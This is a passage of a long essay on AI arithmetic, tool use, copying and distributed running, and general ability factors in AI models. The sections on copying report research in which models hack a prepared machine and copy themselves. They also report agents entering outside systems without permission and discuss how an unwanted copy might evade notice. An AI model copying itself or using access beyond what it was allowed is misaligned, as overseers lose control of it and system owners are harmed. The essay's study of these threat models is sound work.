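The order of the digits also matters. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), models often get the first digit of a product right but the last digit wrong. For people, the last digit is easier. The last digit of 3847 × 9216 is 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, while the first digit could depend on all the other digits. Bai and colleagues' networks had no trouble with last digits, but they read and wrote numbers in reverse, so the last digit came first. The survey lists this reversal among the methods researchers have proposed for improving models' arithmetic.

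Wrong digits also follow patterns that suggest how models represent numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplications. When small Qwen models got one of the last few digits wrong, the digit they wrote was usually still odd or even as it should have been, so they might write 4 instead of 6 but seldom 5. Towards the front of the number, wrong digits tended to be off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Bolton and colleagues infer that these models track whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than they track the digit itself. This fits the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, one of which repeats every two numbers, although they studied addition in different models.

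The most important result for the engineering claim is the contrast between Bai and colleagues' two training methods. The network trained on examples that built up the skill of multiplication in stages scored 100%, while the one trained without them scored 1%. Both ran on hardware that multiplies perfectly, so their skill at multiplication came entirely from training.

### How accurate are models without tools?

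Early language models could do only very short sums. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples, but got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Bai and colleagues note that GPT-4 still failed with four-digit numbers, even after further training on that task.

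By 2025 some small models could do short sums well. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on 10,000 additions and measured accuracies of 77% for Pythia-6.9B, 81% for GPT-J and 98% for Llama3.1-8B, the newest. The models were similar in size, so most of the improvement must have come from better training or design.

Large models can now often multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer such problems immediately, and the models' scores ranged from 31.5% to 99.3%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they could not control how each company ran its model. But the scores do show that a model can be very capable in general and still get most of these problems wrong when it answers immediately.

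Language models still struggle to multiply long numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy with up to eight digits, while smaller ones collapsed at four. All of them failed at 15 digits. A model that got each single-digit product right 99% of the time would show roughly the same decline as the leading models, succeeding on 53% of eight-digit problems and 10% of 15-digit ones. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody knows whether the models work through those products one by one. The models had much less trouble with long numbers in addition, where the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

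Models still don't add with complete reliability. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Except for those that could run code, all the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some were more accurate at certain longer lengths than at shorter ones, which would be very odd in a person.

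In that test, Bie and colleagues prompted the models to write only the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in writing before they give a visible answer, and the researchers do not report how much of this the models did, so the results cannot be classed as either immediate answers or answers after full written work. All of these models have successors, which may do better.

Good measurements of long arithmetic seem to be scarcer for models that reason in writing, with tools ruled out, than for models that answer immediately. Popular mathematics tests don't measure arithmetic on its own. *GSM8K*, for example, consists of word problems and scores only the final answer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* notes that such tests mix understanding the question, planning a solution and calculating, so a low score doesn't show which part went wrong. Some companies' systems may also use tools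 without making this obvious, and Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why recent commercial models can multiply long numbers.

Written reasoning almost certainly helps. Baherwani and colleagues report substantial gains on the kinds of problems they used. How much it helps depends on how reliable each step is. If writing the steps out raised a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step, its success rate on 15-digit multiplication would rise from 10% to 80%. At 99.99% per step, it would seldom fail on any multiplication that a person would want to do by hand. A model could in principle reach these figures on the same hardware.

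### How well did Hofstadter's prediction hold up?

Hofstadter was right that a program that handles ideas does not automatically get the use of the arithmetic underneath it. A model can explain clearly how carrying works and then miss a carry, even though the chip running it does billions of multiplications without error. He was also right that such a program would have a rich concept of each number. The models researchers have examined represent a number's size, its last digit and whether it is even or odd, and they link it to things like the volumes of a journal. Language models are the best evidence so far that the engineering claim is false because, unlike emulations, they were not designed to imitate human weaknesses.

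His idea that these rich concepts would slow the program down has held up less well. In a language model, the different aspects of a number are active at the same time, and a token takes about the same time to compute regardless of how many there are. The model also uses some of these aspects to calculate, finding the last digit of a sum and its approximate size by separate routes.

He also expected machines to be weak at arithmetic for reasons similar to people's, and he was partly right. Models and people both learn arithmetic from examples and seem to remember the sums of single digits. Both also have trouble holding many intermediate results at once. But a model's trouble with groups of three digits comes from its tokens, and people have no similar problem.

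Training has made language models much better at arithmetic. In 2020 they failed at most five-digit additions, but by 2026 they got nearly all four-digit multiplications right in the best cases. They did this without a way to pass a sum from the level of concepts to the hardware's adder. Hofstadter did not claim that a thinking machine could never become good at sums, but he gave little indication of how far training alone would take it. Given enough examples, this indirect way of learning arithmetic works quite well for short numbers, though it had seemed likely to leave a machine slow and error-prone.

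The better models are already far ahead of unaided people on short problems. Few adults could multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. A model that groups digits in threes and answers immediately needs only three tokens for an eight-digit product. At 50 tokens a second, a fairly ordinary speed for a chatbot, that takes less than a tenth of a second after the model has read the question.

The best human calculators are a harder comparison. Shakuntala Devi took 28 seconds to multiply two 13-digit numbers, which involves 169 single-digit products. Suppose a model writes out every product, using ten tokens for each, and produces 50 tokens a second. It will need about 34 seconds, and at 99.9% reliability per step it will get all the products right about 84% of the time. A faster model, or one that writes less, would easily beat her time. But under these assumptions, a model that works in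 writing is in the same range as an exceptional person, while the processor it runs on could do the multiplication in well under a millionth of a second.

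## Does giving the machine a calculator settle the question?

An obvious reply to the evidence about carries and tokens is that it hardly matters, because anyone can give the machine a calculator. If a laboratory built a generally intelligent machine that was hopeless at long division, somebody else could build the same machine with a calculator attached, unless the laboratory kept its methods secret. A machine that could edit its own software might add the calculator itself. It could then use the calculator as easily as it recalled a word, and for practical purposes the calculator would be part of it. On this view, a thinking machine with poor arithmetic is possible but not very interesting.

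Even on this objection, somebody has to add the calculator, so it doesn't support the engineering claim. The objection also depends on a machine with a calculator being superhuman at arithmetic and on that skill being the machine's own, and both assumptions need checking.

### A reliable part and a fallible part

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter accepted that designers could give an intelligent program a pocket calculator, or build one in, and that the program would then do sums quickly. But he argued that joining a reliable, mindless part to an intelligent, fallible one would not make the whole machine reliable, just as a person with a calculator still makes mistakes. He added that anyone who only wants right answers should use the calculator alone.

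Most calculations start as questions about things such as tins, wages or doses. A calculator can't help until someone has turned the question into numbers and operations.

Suppose a warehouse holds 38,472 boxes of 24 tins each and sends out 9,650 tins. The number of tins left is 38,472 × 24 − 9,650 = 913,678. A machine that misreads the problem might subtract the tins from the boxes and enter (38,472 − 9,650) × 24 into its calculator. The calculator would evaluate this correctly as 691,728, so a better calculator would not fix the error.

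The machine can also fail at other steps:

| Step | Example of a mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the problem needs a calculator | Works it out unaided and forgets a borrow | 914,678 |
| Setting up the calculation | Subtracts tins from boxes | 691,728 |
| Sending the numbers | Sends 38,742 instead of 38,472 | 920,158 |
| Reading and using the result | Subtracts the 9,650 tins a second time | 904,028 |

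A machine that makes a rough estimate first will get something over 900,000, so it should detect that 691,728 is wrong. The other three wrong answers are within about 1% of the right one, so a rough estimate won't expose them.

If the machine gets each of the four steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will still get about 4% of its problems wrong even with a perfect calculator. So Hofstadter was right that the whole need not be reliable. But the calculator helps a lot with long numbers, because the only extra work for the machine is copying more digits. Without a calculator, a machine with the same reliability per step would multiply two 15-digit numbers correctly only about 10% of the time.

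### What happens when language models get calculators

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) explains that a tool call and its result are both text, and that the model writes the call token by token in a fixed format. The calculator therefore connects to the model's input and output, not to its internal layers. Only the calculation is exact, and the other steps depend on the model's weights.

Researchers were attaching calculators to language models by the early 2020s. Toolformer, published by a team at Meta in 2023, trained a model to insert calls to a calculator and other tools into its own text, keeping the calls that made the following words easier to predict. Program-aided Language Models, a paper from the same period, had a model write a short program for a computer to run. It also introduced GSM-Hard, a test that puts much larger numbers into school word problems. OpenAI's Codex model solved 23%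 of these problems when it reasoned in writing and did its own arithmetic. When it wrote programs it solved 61%, so it still got 39% wrong even though the arithmetic was exact.

Much stronger models show a similar split between sums and word problems. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave a calculator to six open models, which anyone can download, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They compared each model's answers without the calculator, with compulsory use of it, and with a free choice. These are the results for five of the open models when they had a choice, with the share of problems on which they used the calculator in brackets:

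| Model | Products of 2 to 7 numbers | GSM-Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (97%) | 61% (63%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 100% (100%) | 59% (56%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 100% (100%) | 56% (94%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 29% (11%) | 51% (5%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0% (100%) | 2% (97%) |

The first three models did the pure multiplications perfectly. Another test, squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, gives an idea of how much they relied on the calculator. Qwen3-30B-A3B got every square right when it could use the calculator freely. When Wu and colleagues counted its calculator calls on only a fifth of the problems, it scored 21%, so it must have got almost none of the others right by itself. This probably understates what the model could do unaided, because the researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens. Squaring a 22-digit number, the average length in the test, takes 484 single-digit products,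 far too many to write out in that space.

Word problems were much harder, and using the calculator more did not necessarily help. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 62% when it called the calculator on a fifth of the problems and 61% when it could call it as often as it chose. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test, because replacing a small number with a huge one can turn a sensible problem into nonsense, such as one in which a boy gives away more marbles than he has. Such flaws would help explain why these models did no better than Codex had with its programs.

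The two weakest models failed in different ways. Mistral3.1-24B often didn't use the calculator when it needed to. On the long squares, requiring it to use the calculator corrected 656 of its 1,000 answers, but when it had a choice it missed 305 of those 656. Llama3.2-3B used the calculator on every long square and still got none right. On the word problems, requiring it to use the calculator corrected 10 of its answers and made 219 right answers wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to use the tool or its output, since the calculator worked. It is an extreme case of Hofstadter's two-part machine, in which a perfect calculator made the whole system worse.

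Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied the first step, noticing that a problem needs a calculator. They tested four small models without tools on 4,000 arithmetic problems, running each model ten times on every problem. If a model got a problem wrong even once, they counted that model as needing a calculator for it. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. Qwen3-8B did not use the calculator on 24% of the problems where it needed one, and the other three models did not on 70 to 75%. Qwen3-8B also used the calculator on 45% of the problems it had solved all ten times without one.

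*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that overuse of tools was the more common problem. Its tasks included looking up facts and tracing computer programs as well as arithmetic. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. Telling models that calls were expensive made them use tools less on easy and hard tasks alike, so they lost help they needed on the hard ones. Telling them to reason first about whether they needed a tool sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the calls it was going to make and never wrote a valid one.

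Both teams found that the network often contained information about whether a tool was needed, but that this information did not reliably affect what the model wrote. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity just before it began its answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then used the classifier to start each answer with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", which cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

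Most of these models are small, and leading commercial systems probably use calculators better. GPT-5.5 was the only commercial model in these three studies, and even it skipped many tool calls that would have helped on the word problems. But some of the failures look easy to fix. An unnecessary web search costs money, whereas a calculator on the same computer is practically free, so a developer can have the model use it for every calculation. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew, except in the models that could run code. Setting up the right calculation is harder because the model has to understand the question.

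### Does the calculator belong to the mind that uses it?

If the machine uses its calculator well, someone could still say that the calculator is good at arithmetic and the machine isn't. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives a reason to reject this distinction. It argues that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

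One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can turn a shape mentally, press a button to turn it on the screen, or, in an imagined future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers believe that using the implant would clearly count as thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

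One objection is that a person's real mental abilities are the ones they take everywhere, and they might leave a calculator at home. Clark and Chalmers accept that these portable abilities are interesting in their own right, but they think reliable access is what matters. If people always carried calculators, or had them implanted, the calculators would be part of what they brought to every problem. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people lose some of their abilities when they are asleep or drunk.

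They extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up the address of a museum much as other people recall it, so Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They list four features that make his case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
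2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. It makes little sense for a calculator, which gives results its user has never seen. But a calculator may not need to meet every condition for a belief. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the argument about processes from the argument about beliefs, which she finds more contentious. She illustrates the argument about processes with a calculator that someone always keeps clipped to them.

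An accountant who does every sum on a phone meets the first three conditions fairly well, and so does a language model that uses its calculator for every multiplication. Mistral3.1-24B used its calculator for only 11% of multiplications, so it does not meet the first condition. Availability depends on the product, because a developer can offer the same model with a calculator in one app and without one in another, much as an accountant might have to hand in their phone before an exam.

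If an accountant's phone counts as part of the accountant's mind, many people are already superhuman at arithmetic. If it doesn't, a machine's calculator shouldn't count as part of the machine either, at least when the machine uses it in the same way. The machine seems to have a special advantage only when it has a calculator and the person it is compared with doesn't.

Calling the calculator part of the mind doesn't answer Hofstadter's point about reliability either. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a second Otto, who has written down 51st Street by mistake. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as the first Otto's, so he believes something false and walks to the wrong place. Their third condition may even make a machine less reliable, because a machine that automatically accepts whatever its calculator returns will not notice that 691,728 tins is far too few.

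### Is a machine's connection better than a person's?

A machine might be able to use a calculator faster than a person can, since it doesn't need fingers or a screen. A person processing 10 bits per second takes about five seconds to enter two five-digit numbers and read the answer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can write a 30-token tool call in 0.6 seconds, and the calculation itself takes almost no time. That makes the model roughly eight times faster, although a slow server could remove much of the difference.

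Even a clumsy connection to a tool can be worth using. Clark and Chalmers report that Tetris players take about 300 milliseconds to turn a shape 90 degrees with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds to turn it mentally. They also argue that something can be part of a mind even if its connection is slow, because someone whose memory was slow to reach the rest of their brain would still believe what they remembered.

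A calculator helps a machine more when there are many calculations to do. The machine can call the calculator thousands of times without getting bored, or write one program that does a million sums. People can write programs too, but a model can write a short one in seconds. A model doesn't have to use a keyboard, but it still has to write out the numbers and may copy a digit wrongly.

A built-in module might remove that risk. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes an early argument for building specialised parts into an AI. It describes intelligence as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts. Evolution tends to reuse existing brain circuits even where a human designer would have added a separate part, which fits the way people build arithmetic out of pattern recognition and memory for phrases. Designers of AI are free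 to add the separate part.

In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed a module that would perceive computer code much as the brain's visual cortex perceives a scene, noticing simple features first and then more complex ones. He distinguished this from a program that merely does a job, asking whether a spreadsheet is "a budgetary cortex". A similar module for numbers might let a mind perceive that 913,678 is even and a little over 900,000 as directly as people see that a ball is red. If the module contained an exact adder, the mind could add numbers without having to copy digits or risk misreading the result.

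A mind with a number module could still choose the wrong sum, such as subtracting a number of tins from a number of boxes. Yudkowsky wrote that the module for code would leave the work of turning goals into designs to higher-level thought. A number module would presumably be limited in the same way. It would do the sum it was given, and the rest of the mind would have to choose the right one.

### What the objection establishes

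The calculator objection gives good reason to believe the forecast, at least for arithmetic. Exact calculation takes very little computing power and is useful in many kinds of work, and even some fairly small language models can multiply perfectly once they have a calculator. Developers would need a reason to leave one out, such as testing what a model can do alone or keeping it from running code. Most generally intelligent machines will therefore probably have superhuman arithmetic, although a machine with a calculator may not always use it properly.

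The objection does not support the conceptual claim, because the machine would understand the warehouse problem just as well with the calculator disconnected.

A defender could reply that intelligence includes finding and using tools, so any intelligent machine that needed to do sums would get itself a calculator. That seems likely if the machine has access to a computer and understands its own weaknesses. But people were just as intelligent before pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, and intelligence alone did not let them multiply 13-digit numbers instantly.

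## Can a software mind spread across networks because it is software?

A calculator needs so little memory and computing power that a developer can attach one to almost any AI system. Moving freely through networks needs far more of both, often on computers that belong to someone else. Yet the argument for expecting it is short: an artificial mind would be software, software can go wherever a network goes, and so the mind could too. The machines that slip from computer to computer in films make this look like a single ability, but it combines four:

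1. *Being copyable:* someone else can copy the mind to another computer.
2. *Self-copying:* the mind can make the copy without help.
3. *Persistence:* a copy can keep running where the computer's owner doesn't want it.
4. *Distributed running:* one mind can think with its parts on many distant machines.

Being copyable is the only one of the four abilities that follows from being software. Anyone with a copy of a word processor can install it on a thousand computers, but it doesn't install itself on any of them. The other three abilities depend on the mind's skills, its access to computers and its size.

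The word "moving" is misleading because sending a file leaves the original in place. To get from London to Tokyo, a software mind would have to copy itself to Tokyo and then delete the original in London, or there would be two of it.

### How much there is to copy

Most of a language model is its weights, so copying the model means copying a very large file of numbers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an open model with 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits (10⁸ bits) per second, sending it takes:

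8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 84,000 seconds, or about 23 hours

To run at a normal speed, the model also needs all its weights in the fast memory of AI chips. A common type of chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the 1,050 gigabytes of weights need at least 14 chips, and the text the model is working on needs some memory too. The model uses only 52 billion weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

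The Slammer worm, which copied itself between computers in January 2003, was much smaller. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its length as 376 bytes, or 404 with the addressing information needed to send it. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that its victims were already running, and it sent itself to random addresses without waiting for replies. One infected computer with a 100-megabit connection could in principle send more than 30,000 copies a second. Slammer infected over 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in total, and the traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

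Slammer spread quickly because it was tiny and thousands of computers already had everything it needed to run. It had no intelligence, and its author made two mistakes in the code for generating random addresses, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet.

CAIDA (2003), an internet research centre, estimated that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, going from one copy to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or a little more than two minutes. If every copy of Mistral Large 4 needed 23 hours to send another, the same growth would take about 16 days, and the 75,000 copies would occupy more than a million chips.

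Smaller models need much less. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced open models with as few as 3 billion weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion. The table assumes one byte per weight.

| Program | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits a second | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.00003 seconds | None |
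| Mistral's 3-billion-weight model | 3 gigabytes | 4 minutes | 1 |
| Mistral's 14-billion-weight model | 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 gigabytes | 2.7 hours | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 14 |

Sending times are probably a smaller obstacle than the need for chips. Mistral Large 4 would take 14 minutes to send between data centres over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Developers can compress a model to half a byte per weight, which halves the file and roughly halves the number of chips needed, usually with a small loss of quality. But most computers on the internet have no chips of this kind.

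### Can a model copy itself?

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. To reach its weights, the model needs a tool, such as one that lets it run commands on the computer that stores them. Hofstadter's argument from levels therefore applies to copying as well as to arithmetic.

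A model without that access could still try to pass itself on by teaching another network. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion weights. The model produced a large body of text, and a new network that started with random weights used it to learn to predict what the original would write. Training on about two billion tokens took two or three days on a single chip. On standard tests, the new network then beat guessing by only about a third as much as the original did, and it was improving more and more slowly. Copying the original's file would take less than a minute over a 100-megabit connection and lose nothing.

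Software can copy itself without being intelligent, just as it can do arithmetic without being intelligent. Hintze used networks with about 1.2 million weights that, when prompted, write out a short program. Running the program trains a new network, which can then write out the same program. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 programs were exact copies. These networks have learned only their own program, but they depend on a computer to run it, as Slammer depended on Microsoft's database software.

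A capable model on the open internet would need several different skills to copy itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of these skills. They cover obtaining the model's weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The best models did well on simplified tests of getting money and computing power, but struggled to start a copy and keep their access to the computer it ran on.

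The Institute nonetheless thought these models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simpler than the real actions, and a model would have to complete many of those actions in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The Institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Its judgement covers only models released up to October 2025, and later ones are considerably more capable.

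More recently, Palisade Research tested several of the stages together for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It asked open models to break into a prepared computer with a known weakness and set up a working copy of themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it gained full control of the target 64% of the time, but it produced a copy that ran and responded in only 9 runs (19%). Most runs that got past the break-in then failed to find the model's files. A smaller model, with 35 billion weights, gained control in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a working copy.

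These results show that some existing models can copy themselves, at least when the researchers ask them to and supply a suitable target. They don't show how often a model would succeed if the target's owner were defending it or if the target lacked the right chips.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. An agent can do this without moving to those systems. It can send commands to a distant computer while its weights stay where they are, much as an employee can use an office computer from home.

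A model that moved itself across a network would rely on its skill at breaking into computers and setting up software. A human intruder with the same skills could copy the model to the same place. So although only software can travel this way, its movement depends mostly on skill and access. A generally intelligent machine could presumably learn whatever human intruders know, which is a better reason to expect it to spread through networks than the fact that it is software. But developers have good reasons to keep a model away from its own weights, and few such reasons apply to a calculator.

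### Staying where it is not wanted

A copy that runs without permission needs someone to pay for its hardware or a hardware owner who doesn't notice it. Hintze puts the price of renting one H200, a chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, at $100 to $200 for two days. Mistral Large 4 would need eight, so one copy would cost roughly $400 to $800 a day. On stolen hardware, the owner would bear the cost and have eight expensive chips running hot for no apparent reason. Hintze concludes that a current large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change that.

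Slammer spread quickly but was easy to notice. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the traffic it used, which was safe because hardly any important internet traffic took the same form. By then it had infected nearly every computer it could. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes and lay dormant might have stayed on many machines undetected.

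A model's file could lie dormant on a company's disk, where a terabyte of data is not unusual. But the model can't think or act unless it runs, and running uses electricity and chips, which somebody may notice.

A small model would be much harder to notice. One with 3 billion weights can run on an ordinary laptop, and the laptop's owner might not notice the extra electricity use if someone else's model were running on it. For now, people seem to be protected because models of this size are bad at the skills involved. Hintze asked a range of models to write a self-copying program like the one in his experiments. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open models with 27 and 31 billion weights, but none of the eighteen mostly smaller models he ran on local hardware did. Developers keep getting more ability out of small models, so this protection may not last.

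### One mind on many machines

Perhaps a large mind could avoid the need for 14 chips in one place by using 14 ordinary computers in different cities. Engineers can split a language model like this. Each computer holds a few consecutive layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next. The difficulty is that the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before, so every token has to make the whole journey:

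time per token = computing time + number of hops × delay per hop

With 14 hops of 50 milliseconds each, the network delays alone total 0.7 seconds per token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second in a data centre finishes 1,000 tokens of written reasoning in 20 seconds, but a model spread across the network would take nearly 12 minutes. Faster chips would hardly shorten the delays, because light takes about 28 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic through optical fibre.

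The Petals project measured this effect with software that let volunteers pool their computers over the internet to run models too big for any one of them. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, tested it with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. BLOOM ran at 2.46 tokens a second on three powerful chips in a single server, and at 1.23 on three chips of the same type in separate servers with a simulated network delay of 100 milliseconds. On 14 real servers spread across Europe and North America, many with weaker chips, it ran at 0.83.

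Connection capacity made little difference. When the delay was short, cutting capacity to a tenth reduced the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second, because each hop carries just a few kilobytes per token. The spread-out model processed existing text much faster than it generated new text. The 14 servers processed a batch of existing text at 179 tokens a second, because all the tokens could be sent together.

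Petals was still useful to people without a large server. A single chip can run a model too large for its own memory by loading the weights a few layers at a time from the computer's ordinary memory, but this took about 20 seconds per token with BLOOM.

BLOOM is an old model, and engineers have since found better ways to distribute the work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a model with about 30 billion weights on three computers. Sending data took up 17.8% of the time when the computers shared a data centre, and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. With the paper's improvements, the system produced a total of 67 tokens a second over slow connections of 20 megabits a second. It was generating 32 texts at once, so each grew by only about two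 tokens a second. One of the improvements lets each computer work on some texts while the results for others are in transit, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't speed up any single text.

Another technique increases speed by having a small model on the user's computer guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one journey. If an average of five out of ten guesses are right, each journey yields about six tokens, because the large model adds one of its own. The imaginary model on 14 computers would then write 8 or 9 tokens a second instead of 1.4. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that a combination of such methods kept a distributed model fast enough for conversation with delays of up to 100 milliseconds per hop. Without them, it became too slow at about 25 milliseconds. The benefit depends on how predictable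 the text is, so it may be smallest for difficult, original reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that on slower connections, sending the guesses took more time than it saved.

Engineers who want speed also try to distribute a model as little as possible. *Parallax* (2025), a system for running models on scattered computers, divides each copy of a model among as few machines as it can and keeps them in the same region, because an extra machine adds far more delay than it saves in computing time. Chen and colleagues made their model 21.6% faster on the slowest connections by using two computers instead of three.

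Being spread across a network might slow an emulated brain more than it slows a language model. If the brain's parts had to exchange signals after every simulated millisecond, and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the emulated person would think at least 50 times more slowly than a biological one. A mind spread across the internet is therefore possible, but it would be slower than the same mind in one building and would pause whenever a computer holding some of its layers dropped out and no other could take over.

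### Copies that operators make

Copying still matters. Kaj Sotala, in a 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds, and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), both count it among the advantages such minds would have over people. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and nobody can copy a trained one. Hintze's figures imply that training even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B took on the order of 10²³ operations, but anyone with the file can copy the trained model in under a minute.

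Companies already run thousands of copies of a popular model, each complete within one data centre and each serving many users at a time. A real system could hold thousands of conversations at once this way. It would avoid the delays of a distributed mind, because each copy needs to contact the others only to share information. An operator can add copies when demand rises, give a hundred of them different parts of a problem, or restore one from a backup.

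The copies have the same weights, so they start with the same skills and tend to make the same mistakes. They don't automatically share what they learn afterwards. If one copy works out how a customer's accounts are organised, the others don't have that information until a person or program passes on the first copy's notes or retrains the weights.

The forecast therefore looks much stronger for copying than for free movement. An operator with one generally intelligent machine and enough spare chips would have an obvious reason to run more copies, and could do so within hours, even if the machine couldn't copy itself.

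## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

A language model that beats another at science questions usually beats it at programming and mathematics too, so models seem to show a pattern like the one in people's test scores. But each model is far better at some tasks than at others, and new models tend to be weak at the same tasks as old ones. Both can be true because one model can beat another at every task and still be much worse at some tasks than at others.

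### A general factor in models' scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, models that score high on it tend to do well on every benchmark, so it plays the same role as g does in people. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

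Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, though they thought it might reflect achievement, as school grades do, more than intelligence. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation among dozens of public models, and three components for about 97%.

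The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. An analysis can find only the abilities that its tests measure, and psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence. AI may also need different tests from those used for humans.

More recently, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on 15 to 17 benchmarks (its page gives both numbers) and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

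Correlations of this size imply a large general factor. If there are k benchmarks on the same scale, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be 6%.

Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form:

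expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Finding the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores makes it possible to compare models that have few tests in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

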